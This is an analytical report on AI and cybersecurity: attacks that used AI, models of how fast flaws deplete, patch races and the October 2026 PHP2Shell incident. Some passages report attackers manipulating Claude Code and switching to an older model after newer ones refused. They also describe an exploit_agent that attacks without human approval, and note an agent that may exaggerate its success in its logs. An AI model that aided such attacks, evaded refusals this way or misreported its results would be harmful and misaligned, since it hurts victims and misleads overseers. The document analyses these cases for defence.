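These interests are a good reason to discount forecasts and dramatic language, but a weaker reason to reject counts, especially counts that don't help the company publishing them. Google sells protection against attacks, yet it published the 0.23% figure that sceptics quote. AISI sells no security products, and its tests found the same rapid growth in ability that the developers describe.

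Sceptics can also have a commercial interest. VulnCheck's data on the few flaws attackers use is worth more if most flaws don't matter. Software makers would save money if governments decided that no new rules were needed. Most of the people who investigate break-ins have a commercial interest, so it is better to ask what each of them saw and whether anyone else could check it than to ignore them all.

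### Attacks that used AI

By late 2026, several companies had reported real attacks in which AI did a substantial part of the work. The evidence varies a lot in quality.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted a state-linked spying campaign. According to the security company HUMAN Security, the attackers manipulated Claude Code into writing malicious programs, analysing networks and preparing break-ins at about thirty organisations. Anthropic was well placed to know what the model did because it could observe how the attackers used it. But outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's records, and the figure of thirty counts the organisations targeted, not successful break-ins. HUMAN Security also points out that spying on valuable targets differs greatly from everyday crime, which most organisations are more likely to face.

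In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a program that got past two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. Criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack, and there is no known damage. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password.

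Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence is better for AI's role in writing the exploit, which was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score, both typical of text from a language model. That suggests a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked the model for the exploit. Google also cited the type of flaw, a contradiction in the tool's logic, which models detect more easily than older automatic scanners do.

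The clearest case is a card-theft campaign that the security firm Gambit described in September 2026. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) reports that the campaign had been running since at least July and had placed card-stealing code on at least 119 websites. The attacker also took details of more than 600,000 valid cards from two companies. One AI agent searched possible targets for weaknesses, a second tried to break in through them, and a third coordinated the work and continued it after a break-in. In five days in September, the agents got into 27 organisations to varying degrees.

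A person still directed the campaign. According to TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards*, the operator typed 1,951 short instructions to the coordinating agent, usually to start an attack or suggest a next step. That agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused. Scanning a target cost $25 on average, and AI use for the whole campaign cost at most $18,000, or about three cents per stolen card.

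Gambit recovered one of the attacker's servers and saw the malicious code running on victims' websites, which is much stronger evidence than the style of a program. Some details still come from the AI's own claims in the server's records, and an agent may exaggerate its success. Criminals also stole card details this way long before they had AI agents. Silent Push, for example, has described another large skimming network that targets customers of at least six payment companies. The cheap labour is therefore the new element, as expected from the economic argument for more attacks.

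This campaign also shows a gap in the statistics on flaws. The agents mainly chose websites with custom-built software, and the public catalogue seldom includes flaws in a single company's own website. Break-ins through uncatalogued flaws would not appear in Google's count of 141 exploited flaws for 2026, so the exploitation rate can be low even when many attacks succeed.

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that it had found a server running exploit_agent, a system that compares the code of popular web programs before and after a patch, works out what the patch repaired, then writes an exploit and runs it without human approval. Ten weeks earlier, Help Net Security had reported that it knew of no fully autonomous attacks. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. But Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre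 exploit_agent* notes that Google published neither a verified list of victims nor the number of successful break-ins. The discovery shows that someone built and used such a system, but not that it worked well.

Another attack did clear harm, but AI's role in it is uncertain. In August 2026 attackers hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut's print servers, four days after they became public. Investigators suspect that the attackers used AI to help write the exploit and choose targets, according to TechRadar's *Google affirme avoir découvert la première cyberattaque entièrement autonome*. Skilled people have often attacked that quickly without AI, so speed alone is poor evidence that AI was involved.

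### Why a quiet year proves little

The attackers in these cases mostly did not have the best models. Google's figures on flaws end in August 2026, before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and the card thief had to use Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. Low harm from weaker models is poor evidence of what criminals will do once they can download much stronger ones.

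Attackers may also have done harm that nobody has seen. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that zero-days rose only slightly in 2026 either because AI is not yet good enough to find many important new flaws, or because governments and exploit brokers are finding them and keeping quiet. He thinks the second is less likely, because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws. But Charrier and colleagues warn that their counts include only detected attacks, and many network devices at the edge of an organisation cannot run the software that would detect one.

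A further problem is that when disasters are rare, a year without one is weak evidence about how likely they are. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 10% a year under one theory and 1% under another. A year without a catastrophe then has a 90% chance under the first theory and a 99% chance under the second. Someone who thought both theories equally likely at the start of the year should, after a quiet one, still give the first a chance of 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, down from 50%.

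Warnings are equally weak evidence of an emergency when no harm has followed. A security company has reason to warn its customers whether the danger is large or small, so another warning should not change anyone's mind much. The number of disclosed flaws may rise only because more people are looking for them. After two PHP flaws were patched in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, but they did not work, and many were apparently written by AI. Some Reddit users called that period "Black October", but their list of incidents mixed newly disclosed flaws with actual break-ins.

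People who warn of an emergency should also not treat an attack as proof that they were right and a quiet year as proof that their warnings worked, because then no evidence could prove them wrong. It is unclear whether Log4Shell's aftermath was mild because the warnings worked or because the danger was overstated, and the same doubt will apply to any quiet year that follows heavy spending on security.

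### Evidence that would favour each side

According to Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*, Google expects simple attacks by AI agents to need almost no human help within one to three months of its November report, and sophisticated attacks to become fully autonomous within three to six. If investigators have found no fully autonomous sophisticated attack by the middle of May 2027, the sceptics will have a stronger case, at least about the pace of change.

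A longer test would begin when criminals can download a model as good as Mythos Preview. If a year then passed with about 11 zero-days a month, few of them used by criminals, and no unusual rise in ransomware losses, it would be hard to argue that AI had caused an emergency. The evidence would be even stronger if organisations that took ordinary precautions, such as patching and two-factor authentication, continued to escape most attacks.

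Several more months like August 2026 would count against the sceptics, particularly if criminals rather than spies used most of the zero-days. So would a rise in break-ins at small organisations that attackers used to ignore, because cheap AI labour should affect them first. The most worrying evidence would be AI agents repeatedly getting past alert security teams at well-run companies. Google says today's attack agents trade stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. If they became harder to catch, that would undermine the sceptics' advice as well as their forecast.

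Investigators should count successful attacks each year among the same group of organisations, such as the customers of a large insurer. Worldwide totals rise when more people look for attacks, and they omit attacks that victims never notice.

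## Does finding flaws use them up?

Attackers use few disclosed flaws, but that does not settle whether mass searches such as Anthropic's will leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit next year. That depends on how many flaws exist and whether attackers would have found the ones that defenders fix.

Dan Geer, a security specialist who worked for the US intelligence agencies' investment firm In-Q-Tel, asked in a 2014 conference speech whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each fix noticeably shrinks the supply if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. Geer wanted the US government to outbid every other buyer of flaws and then publish what it bought, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse.

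### A model of the supply

Suppose a program has N flaws, all equally easy to find. Defenders find and fix D of them. Attackers search independently and find A. Each flaw the attackers find has a D/N chance of already being fixed, so on average they are left with A(1 − D/N) flaws they can use.

If defenders fix 80 flaws and attackers find 10, the result varies greatly with N:

| Flaws in the program (N) | Flaws attackers expect to keep |
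|---|---|
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.92 |

The same work removes four-fifths of the attackers' finds in the first program and less than a hundredth in the last.

Even the first result is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers may need only one flaw to break in. If defenders have fixed 80 of 100 flaws, attackers who find ten of the 100 at random still have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. If defenders have fixed 95, the chance is about 42%. Fixing most of the flaws therefore makes attacks rarer long before it stops a determined attacker.

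Some flaws are easier to find than others, so the number that matters is how many attackers' tools can find. A program might have 10,000 flaws, of which today's AI models can find only 100. Fixing 80 of those would be very useful this year. But if next year's models can find 1,000, attackers will have new flaws to exploit, and defenders will have to search again with the new models.

### When both sides search harder

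AI makes searching cheaper for attackers and defenders alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used the same formula to ask who benefits when both increase their effort. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if the two sides always find equal numbers:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers expect to keep |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
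| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Once defenders have found half of the flaws, they increasingly find the ones attackers have found too, and the number attackers can use falls. If defenders find four times as many flaws as attackers, that number peaks at about six instead of 25, but still when defenders have found half.

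Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border achieves little because an invader can go around it, so building the second half is worth far more than building the first. In a shorter version for War on the Rocks, they wrote that defenders would eventually find every flaw that anyone can find, leaving none for attackers.

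That ending depends on three assumptions they state: neither side's discoveries make the other's more likely, nobody adds new flaws, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. They report that the pattern still holds if discoveries overlap or searching gets harder. New flaws are a bigger problem, and they expect defenders to win decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers add them.

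Their formula also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it. In practice, D has to count installed fixes. Maintainers have patched so few of the flaws Anthropic reported that a large increase in searching could leave defenders on the wrong side of the peak.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result helps only organisations that invest. If attackers spend more and a water company spends nothing, the water company never reaches a later stage in which it benefits. The think tank CNAS (2025) raises the related problem that the best AI results increasingly require long, expensive runs. Defenders may be unable to afford these for all their software, while an attacker can pick one part of it. For example, a company with 100 programs, each with 100 flaws, might be able to find 1,000 flaws, or ten per program. If an attacker finds 30 flaws in one program, the company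 will, on average, have found three of them, leaving the attacker with 27.

Experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) broadly expected the pattern that the model predicts. They thought the balance would favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. These are opinions, and the ten-year figure is too precise for a forecast that far ahead, but the respondents did not expect attackers to keep a large advantage permanently.

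### Depletion before AI

Twenty years before Mythos, researchers were arguing about whether searching for flaws depletes them. In 2004, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* suggested that much of the effort spent finding flaws might be wasted. He followed individual releases of software, because each release ships with a fixed set of flaws. If searching uses them up, people should report fewer as the release ages. According to Ozment and Schechter, who later checked his work, he found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. He found one for a version of Red Hat Linux, but other causes could have explained it.

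Ozment and Schechter thought Rescorla's data were too limited, and in *Milk or Wine* (2006) they studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. They gathered 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code to find when each was introduced. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. In their data, 39 of the 87 were fixed during the first five releases, 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five.

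This was strong statistical evidence of a decline, but the decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people eventually found went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years. Ozment's earlier analysis, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had shown a faster decline, but he withdrew that part when more data became available. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both programs became less vulnerable.

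The number of reports can also fall because fewer people are looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter could not correct for this, because reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. Some evidence now suggests that the searchers of that period missed a lot. The security company Forescout mentions that Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found a flaw in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That flaw must have been in the code for nearly the whole period covered by the 2006 study.

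The older figures also show how little anyone knows about N. In the worst OpenBSD release, people had reported 33 flaws per million lines of new or changed code. Google estimated about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code in Android, counting only memory flaws. At these rates FFmpeg, a video program with 1.5 million lines, would contain about 50 flaws or about 1,500. The 21 that depthfirst's AI agent found would be 42% of the total at the lower rate and 1.4% at the higher one, so a defender could be well on the way to finding them all or have barely begun.

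### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Defenders can benefit without using up the supply of flaws if they tend to fix the ones attackers are about to find. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw, and their estimates differed.

In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, and outsiders found only about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead studied public records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that 15–20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

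The samples probably explain much of the difference. People who keep exploits for years prefer flaws that others will not find, while many people search popular browsers for flaws to earn rewards, and they find some of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the RAND study the most sophisticated up to 2019, but not conclusive. On either estimate, an attacker holding ten secret flaws would still have eight or nine of them a year later, so defenders' searches in those years removed few of the flaws attackers held.

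Rescorla saw an awkward consequence. A researcher who finds a flaw and reports it causes some harm, because publishing the fix tells every attacker about the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. If the researcher keeps quiet, harm follows only if an attacker finds the flaw too. He concluded that reporting reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw, C_priv is the damage from attacks while the flaw is secret, and C_pub is the damage from attacks after it becomes public. If C_priv is $1 million and C_pub is $4 million, p has to exceed 80%. That is far above either estimate from 2017, although those estimates cover only one year and p covers the whole life of the software. If automatic updates cut C_pub to $250,000, p has to exceed only 20%. The case for mass searching is therefore much stronger for a browser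 that updates itself than for an industrial controller that nobody patches.

Critics doubted from the beginning that p was so low. In a 2004 exchange on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that, in his long experience, people do find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, pointed out that discoveries come in clusters, because once a new type of mistake becomes known, many people search for it at the same time.

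AI could strengthen this effect, since thousands of people now search for flaws with a few similar models. Suppose defenders' models are sure to find half of the flaws that attackers find, and the rest overlap only by chance. In the program with 10,000 flaws, attackers would keep about five of their ten flaws instead of 9.92. If the certain overlap were 90%, they would keep about one. When flaws are dense, the number attackers keep depends far more on the overlap between the two sides' tools than on how many flaws defenders fix.

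There are signs in 2026 that separate searches find the same flaws. AI Central (2026) reports that two teams using rival models found the PHP2Shell flaws within days of each other, after the code had been in use for more than a decade. But people notice such coincidences and have no reason to point out the many flaws that only one team found. The roughly 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that runs of its own models often reach the same bug, though some may come from a single search that hit one bug in several ways.

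Other results point the opposite way. Anthropic and depthfirst both searched FFmpeg in the first half of 2026, and depthfirst, which reported later, still listed 21 flaws that nobody had made public, though Anthropic may have found some of them but not yet disclosed them. Forescout used AI tools to examine OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, and found four unknown flaws, including one that Forescout's analysts had missed in an earlier manual search. That is a very small sample, but it suggests that old estimates of how often people find the same flaws are a poor guide to AI.

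Giving defenders first access to new models would help most if the flaws that weaker models find are a subset of those that stronger models find. Defenders with this year's best model could then find and fix nearly every flaw that a criminal could find with last year's open-weight model, even in a program with thousands of other flaws. The case for early access is much weaker if each model misses different flaws, or if two runs of the same model find different flaws by chance.

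### Results from repeated searches

Firefox is the most useful example, because different models searched it within a few months. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. Mythos Preview later found 271, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity. If the two lists don't overlap, Opus 4.6 had found less than 8% of the combined total.

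Mozilla made 423 fixes that April, from all sources, compared with 20–30 in a typical earlier month, according to the security vendor Radware's *the exploitable gap*. People had been searching Firefox for flaws for two decades and paying outsiders for reports. The jump is strong evidence that they had not come close to finding all the flaws a better searcher could.

It is much weaker evidence that flaws are inexhaustible. Mythos was a stronger model, and Mozilla had also built a better system around it. Pesoli and colleagues describe a system that writes its own tests, runs many searches in parallel and discards duplicates. Both changes bring more flaws within reach, so they would raise the yield even if each search found nearly every flaw its method could find. The analyst firm Futurum's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber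 found more than 400 flaws that would let an ordinary program take control of an operating system's kernel. That was also a first search by a new, specialised model.

Anthropic's open-source figures look more like depletion. If its scans began when Project Glasswing did, they produced about 500 candidate flaws a day until late May and 91 a day from then until November. However, Anthropic was also shifting from finding flaws to fixing them, and we can't tell whether flaws had become harder to find without knowing how much it scanned in each period. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem with human searchers.

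Curl may be the best example of a program running low on flaws to find. Stenberg found no serious vulnerability among the Anthropic reports he had judged by November. Curl's record suggests that a well-maintained program of modest size can get to the point where even a strong model finds little of importance, at least until a stronger model arrives.

### The cost of a usable flaw

Defenders can discourage attackers without fixing every flaw. If a search costs $50 for each flaw it finds, roughly what depthfirst spent on FFmpeg, and defenders have already fixed 80% of the flaws within reach, an attacker spends an average of $250 to find each unfixed one. If they have fixed 99%, the attacker spends $5,000. Each fix raises the attacker's cost by more than the one before, so early fixes have little effect. In a program with 10,000 flaws, the first 80 fixes raise the cost from $50 to only $50.40.

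Pesoli and colleagues, who all have ties to security companies, expect easier searching for flaws to help defenders in a different way. An attacker who wants to break into a modern phone usually needs several flaws that work together, reliably and without being noticed. AI makes it much easier to list suspected flaws, but the rest of the attacker's work remains difficult. A defender needs to do much less, since a test that shows a flaw is real may be enough to justify a fix. Easier searching therefore helps defenders more than attackers, provided that somebody has time to write and release the fix.

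Exploit prices from before the newest models support part of this argument. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for a method of breaking into an iPhone and up to $3 million for one that worked on Chrome. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade saying that prices multiplied as manufacturers hardened their products. Prices could also have risen because governments became keener to buy. But if usable flaws in phones were as plentiful as Geer's dense case implies, sellers would have had trouble charging millions for them.

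Few products get as much attention as an iPhone. If only one water company uses a program, nobody may have fixed any of its flaws, and an attacker may need only one that is easy to exploit. The $50 search would then cost the attacker close to $50 per usable flaw.

### New flaws in new code

Programmers add new flaws while defenders are removing old ones. Of the 140 flaws in the OpenBSD study, 53 came from code written after the study period began. Shi and colleagues found no general improvement in the security of the code that OpenBSD and Firefox developers write, so the gains in both programs seem to have come more from removing old flaws than from adding fewer new ones.

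If a program gains F flaws a year and defenders remove a share r of its existing flaws each year, the number of flaws settles at F/r. With 100 new flaws a year and 20% removed, it settles at 500. AI that helps defenders remove 50% would bring it down to 200. But if programmers also used AI to ship three times as much code, with the same number of flaws per line, it would settle at 600, and the program would be less safe than before despite the better searching.

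*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* quotes a forecast that AI will give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but will also help them design products with fewer flaws. Bun's port to Rust showed both effects on a small scale. AI models wrote more code than any team could review closely, but they wrote it in a safer language.

Defenders can, however, search new code before attackers have a copy. If a check before release caught 80% of the flaws in the tripled output, only 60 a year would reach users, and the number remaining would settle at 120. The check may work less well if the same model writes and reviews the code, because it may miss the same mistakes both times. Having a different model review the code, or proving it correct, would be a better check.

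Determining which of these outcomes to expect would require measuring how many exploitable flaws per line AI-written code still has when it is released, compared with human code that does the same job. The measurement would need regular updating, because the models that write code and the models that search it for flaws both keep changing.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists both the abundance of flaws and AI's ability to find subtle ones as unknown. Researchers could estimate both with a method biologists use to count fish, which is to catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For software, two teams search the same version of a program without sharing results. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 40, and 12 are on both lists, the second team has found 12 of the first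 team's 60, or a fifth. Its 40 flaws are therefore probably about a fifth of all those within reach, which puts the total at about 200.

Two teams using similar models would find more of the same flaws than chance predicts, which would make the estimate too low. The test is more reliable when the teams use different models and methods. Repeating it after the flaws are fixed, with the same models and spending, would show directly whether searching uses flaws up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run it on a few dozen open-source programs for a small fraction of what they already spend on scanning, and publish only the totals.

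Such a test still would not show which flaws attackers find, since attackers do not publish lists. But investigators sometimes capture attackers' servers, as Gambit did in the card-theft case and Google did with exploit_agent. If those servers hold records of flaws that were still secret, comparing them with the private lists of Anthropic and other defenders would show what share of attackers' own discoveries defenders had already made, which is the overlap that matters most.

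## Can fixes reach users before attacks do?

Even when defenders find a flaw first, they have to publish the patch before most machines can install it. Publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see roughly where the flaw was. In the invented image library, the new version would contain one extra check on the size of the picture, which would show an attacker that the old version lacked it. Every machine still running the old version therefore becomes easier to attack once the patch is published.

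Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take a skilled person time. Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay* quotes Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, as saying most attacks the company saw in the past came after somebody had published a working exploit. He thinks AI lets attackers act within hours or even minutes of a vulnerability's details becoming public, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November does this work automatically.

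The number of machines still exposed at that moment depends on how quickly owners install the patch. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines install it every h days. After t days, the share still exposed is 0.5^(t/h):

| Days since the patch | Half patched every 30 days | Half patched every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 63% |
| 10 | 79% | 10% |
| 30 | 50% | 0.1% |

Owners who patch ten times as fast are almost all safe if attackers need a month to write an exploit, but nearly two-thirds of their machines are still exposed if attackers need only two days. But real owners don't patch at a steady rate. Some machines update themselves within hours and others never do, so the share exposed may fall quickly at first and then hardly at all.

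### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP started a race between fixes and attacks across a large part of the web. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose language is known, including every WordPress site. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Site owners needed a new version of PHP to remove them, because the flaws were in PHP itself rather than in the sites' own pages or add-ons.

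In 2024, a PHP developer reviewing the results of an outside security audit noticed signs of one of the flaws, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The developers could not agree on a fix and prioritised clearer problems. They have since called the delay an organisational failure. The PHP Foundation, which funds and coordinates much of the work, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026).

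On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server through the flaw. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported another route on 24 August. According to The Vanguard USA, Calif had used AI tools under an OpenAI programme, so its search and OpenAI's may not have been fully independent. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said nobody had dealt with the bug earlier because no human attacker could use it.

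The developers now made the repair their top priority and planned to release it on 22 October. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the Foundation's account of the following days with the web company's own traffic records, and *Cloudflare détecte des millions de tentatives d'exploitation* reproduces a post by Cloudflare about its firewall. With Amazon's later discovery added, the sequence was:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
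|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online with a wrong severity score |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces an urgent patch and brings it forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare's firewall rules protect its customers |
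| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch |

The first leak seems to have been a misunderstanding. A self-employed consultant posted the catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News, then apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard had received the patch early so that its customers could update on release day. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the Foundation accused Chainguard of ignoring weeks of coordination and letting attackers study the fix before most defenders could get it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted other researchers first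 and released the fix to everyone, not only customers.

Fastly saw the first tools hours before Chainguard's release, so the release cannot have started the scanning. None of the known leaks explains the attempt on 17 October. Amazon found that attempt only by searching old records after the patch came out, and does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws.

The advance notice gave administrators about 18 hours to prepare. It did not describe the flaws or name the affected versions, so Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised them to list every machine with PHP, find out who updates it and plan a maintenance window. Log4j's users had to search for affected machines while attacks were under way. However, the PHP notice also gave attackers time to prepare.

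Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that night. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update at once or go offline until they could. Ministers later said 32 British government services had gone offline, largely as a precaution. French, Belgian and Dutch authorities also suspended services, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice. In Japan, the Finance Ministry and the bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some online functions, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*.

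The new versions did not reach everyone. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists fixed releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5. For 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which no longer receive regular updates, the developers supplied only the changed source code, for people who could build PHP themselves. They supplied nothing for older versions. Nearly 73% of installations run unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware, although some of their owners could get a fixed version from another supplier.

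### Whether the attacks succeeded

In early accounts, Amazon said attackers were widely exploiting the flaws, while PHP Foundation director Elizabeth Barron knew of no successful takeover. Both could be right, because Amazon and Cloudflare were mainly describing attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* notes that Amazon could not tell whether the attempts on its decoys would have worked on real systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation when it issued its alert.

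Fastly explains that a firewall company can see a request arrive but may not be able to tell whether an attack succeeded. About a third of the traffic from tools named after PHP2Shell was also labelled as defensive checking, and those requests did behave like harmless probes. Fastly tested two widely shared signs of an attack and found that more than 98% of the matching requests belonged to an older, unrelated campaign. Prince's figure, in the millions, is therefore a poor measure of danger, though the rapid rise does show how many people reacted to the news.

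The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in but withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. The first confirmed break-in was on a researcher's decoy server running the last version before the fix. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, checked the evidence.

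About three weeks after the patch, the security consultant Daniel Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. He had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that earlier break-ins might still come to light. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that by 19 November the firm Dream had identified dozens of compromised firewalls, and that suspected Chinese hackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a network affiliated with the US government.

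Fast patching doesn't explain why there were so few victims. Censys, an internet-scanning company cited by Cybernews, found that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked the patch 29 days after its release. If owners patched at a steady rate, the half-life was at least 29 days, close to the slow case in the example. The count of unpatched servers may be too high, because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers had proved unreliable. Even if the true count were half as large, more than 12 million servers would still have been open to attack.

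A better explanation is that the attack was hard to carry out. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said that most of the public exploits, many of them written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems (TechRadar, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026). He expected them to improve, and VulnCheck has already built one that works against several versions. If the first public exploit had been reliable, attackers could have used it on nearly every server on the first day. PHP2Shell is therefore some evidence against the most pessimistic predictions about AI-written exploits, but it is not evidence that patches arrive in time.

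### Too many patches at once

PHP was one of several emergencies that week. GitLab fixed a flaw that had been in its software for 12 years of releases, which it gave the maximum severity score, and Oracle fixed a serious flaw in Java. Browser makers also received an email containing eight secret keys that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had issued. Websites use such keys to prove their identity, but these were so short that anyone could guess them, and one was the number 4. According to the Hindustan Times, browsers could block the keys quickly, but many Linux systems and other programs needed separate updates. Security staff had to work on all these problems at once, and AI probably helped find most of them.

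Nearly 17,500 new flaws entered the US National Vulnerability Database in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to Yahoo Finance calculations reported in IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). The total for 2026 had passed 100,000, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Most organisations use only a small part of the affected software, but they still have to work out which part. Spending one minute on each of October's entries would take about 290 hours, nearly two people's full-time work for the month.

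Some of this work produces no fixes. PHP's developers published 15 flaws between July and October and also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The queue Anthropic's scans created for other volunteers has the same cause. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reports that the next PHP 8.5 release, on 19 November, fixed 18 more flaws, several of them critical, so administrators who had just installed the October patch had to patch again.

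Defenders don't need to rush every patch. The median exploited flaw took 80 days to reach VulnCheck's list, and in that time even owners who patch half their remaining machines every 30 days would have patched 84% of their machines. But attackers had used nearly a quarter of the listed flaws by the day of publication. An owner who could tell which flaws attackers would use early could rush a few patches and test the others properly. PHP2Shell shows how that judgement can fail. In 2024, the people who knew the code best set the problem aside because they thought nobody could exploit it.

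### The cost of haste

A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. If one patch in 200 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 100 a year should expect an outage every two years, and one that installs 400 should expect two a year. Testing each patch lowers the risk but leaves the machine exposed for longer, and a team with four times as many patches has less time to test each one.

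Many people suspected this trade-off when several large American organisations had outages in November 2026. The causes they gave, which Mother Jones collected, mostly don't mention patching:

| Organisation | Stated cause | Publicly linked to patching? |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (an internal communications system) | Work on patches for a flaw announced in October | Yes |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Routers flooding its systems with data, for reasons not yet announced | No |
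| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware | No |
| Microsoft | A problem during an earlier upgrade of network capacity | No |

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, drew the link at the National Security Agency, saying that people had found the flaw with heavy help from AI. He and others in the administration also thought the outages were so strange that they must have a common cause. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI was forcing companies and agencies to patch many systems at once, faster than the systems could handle. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, told analysts that the "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes" were partly to blame for recent outages.

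Arora may know more than the public does, since his company serves many large organisations, but it also sells products to people worried about patching. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft both denied that their outages were related to cybersecurity. They could be wrong, or a team busy with patches could have made an unrelated mistake, but nobody has published evidence of either. So far, only one of the four outages is known to have resulted from hurried patching.

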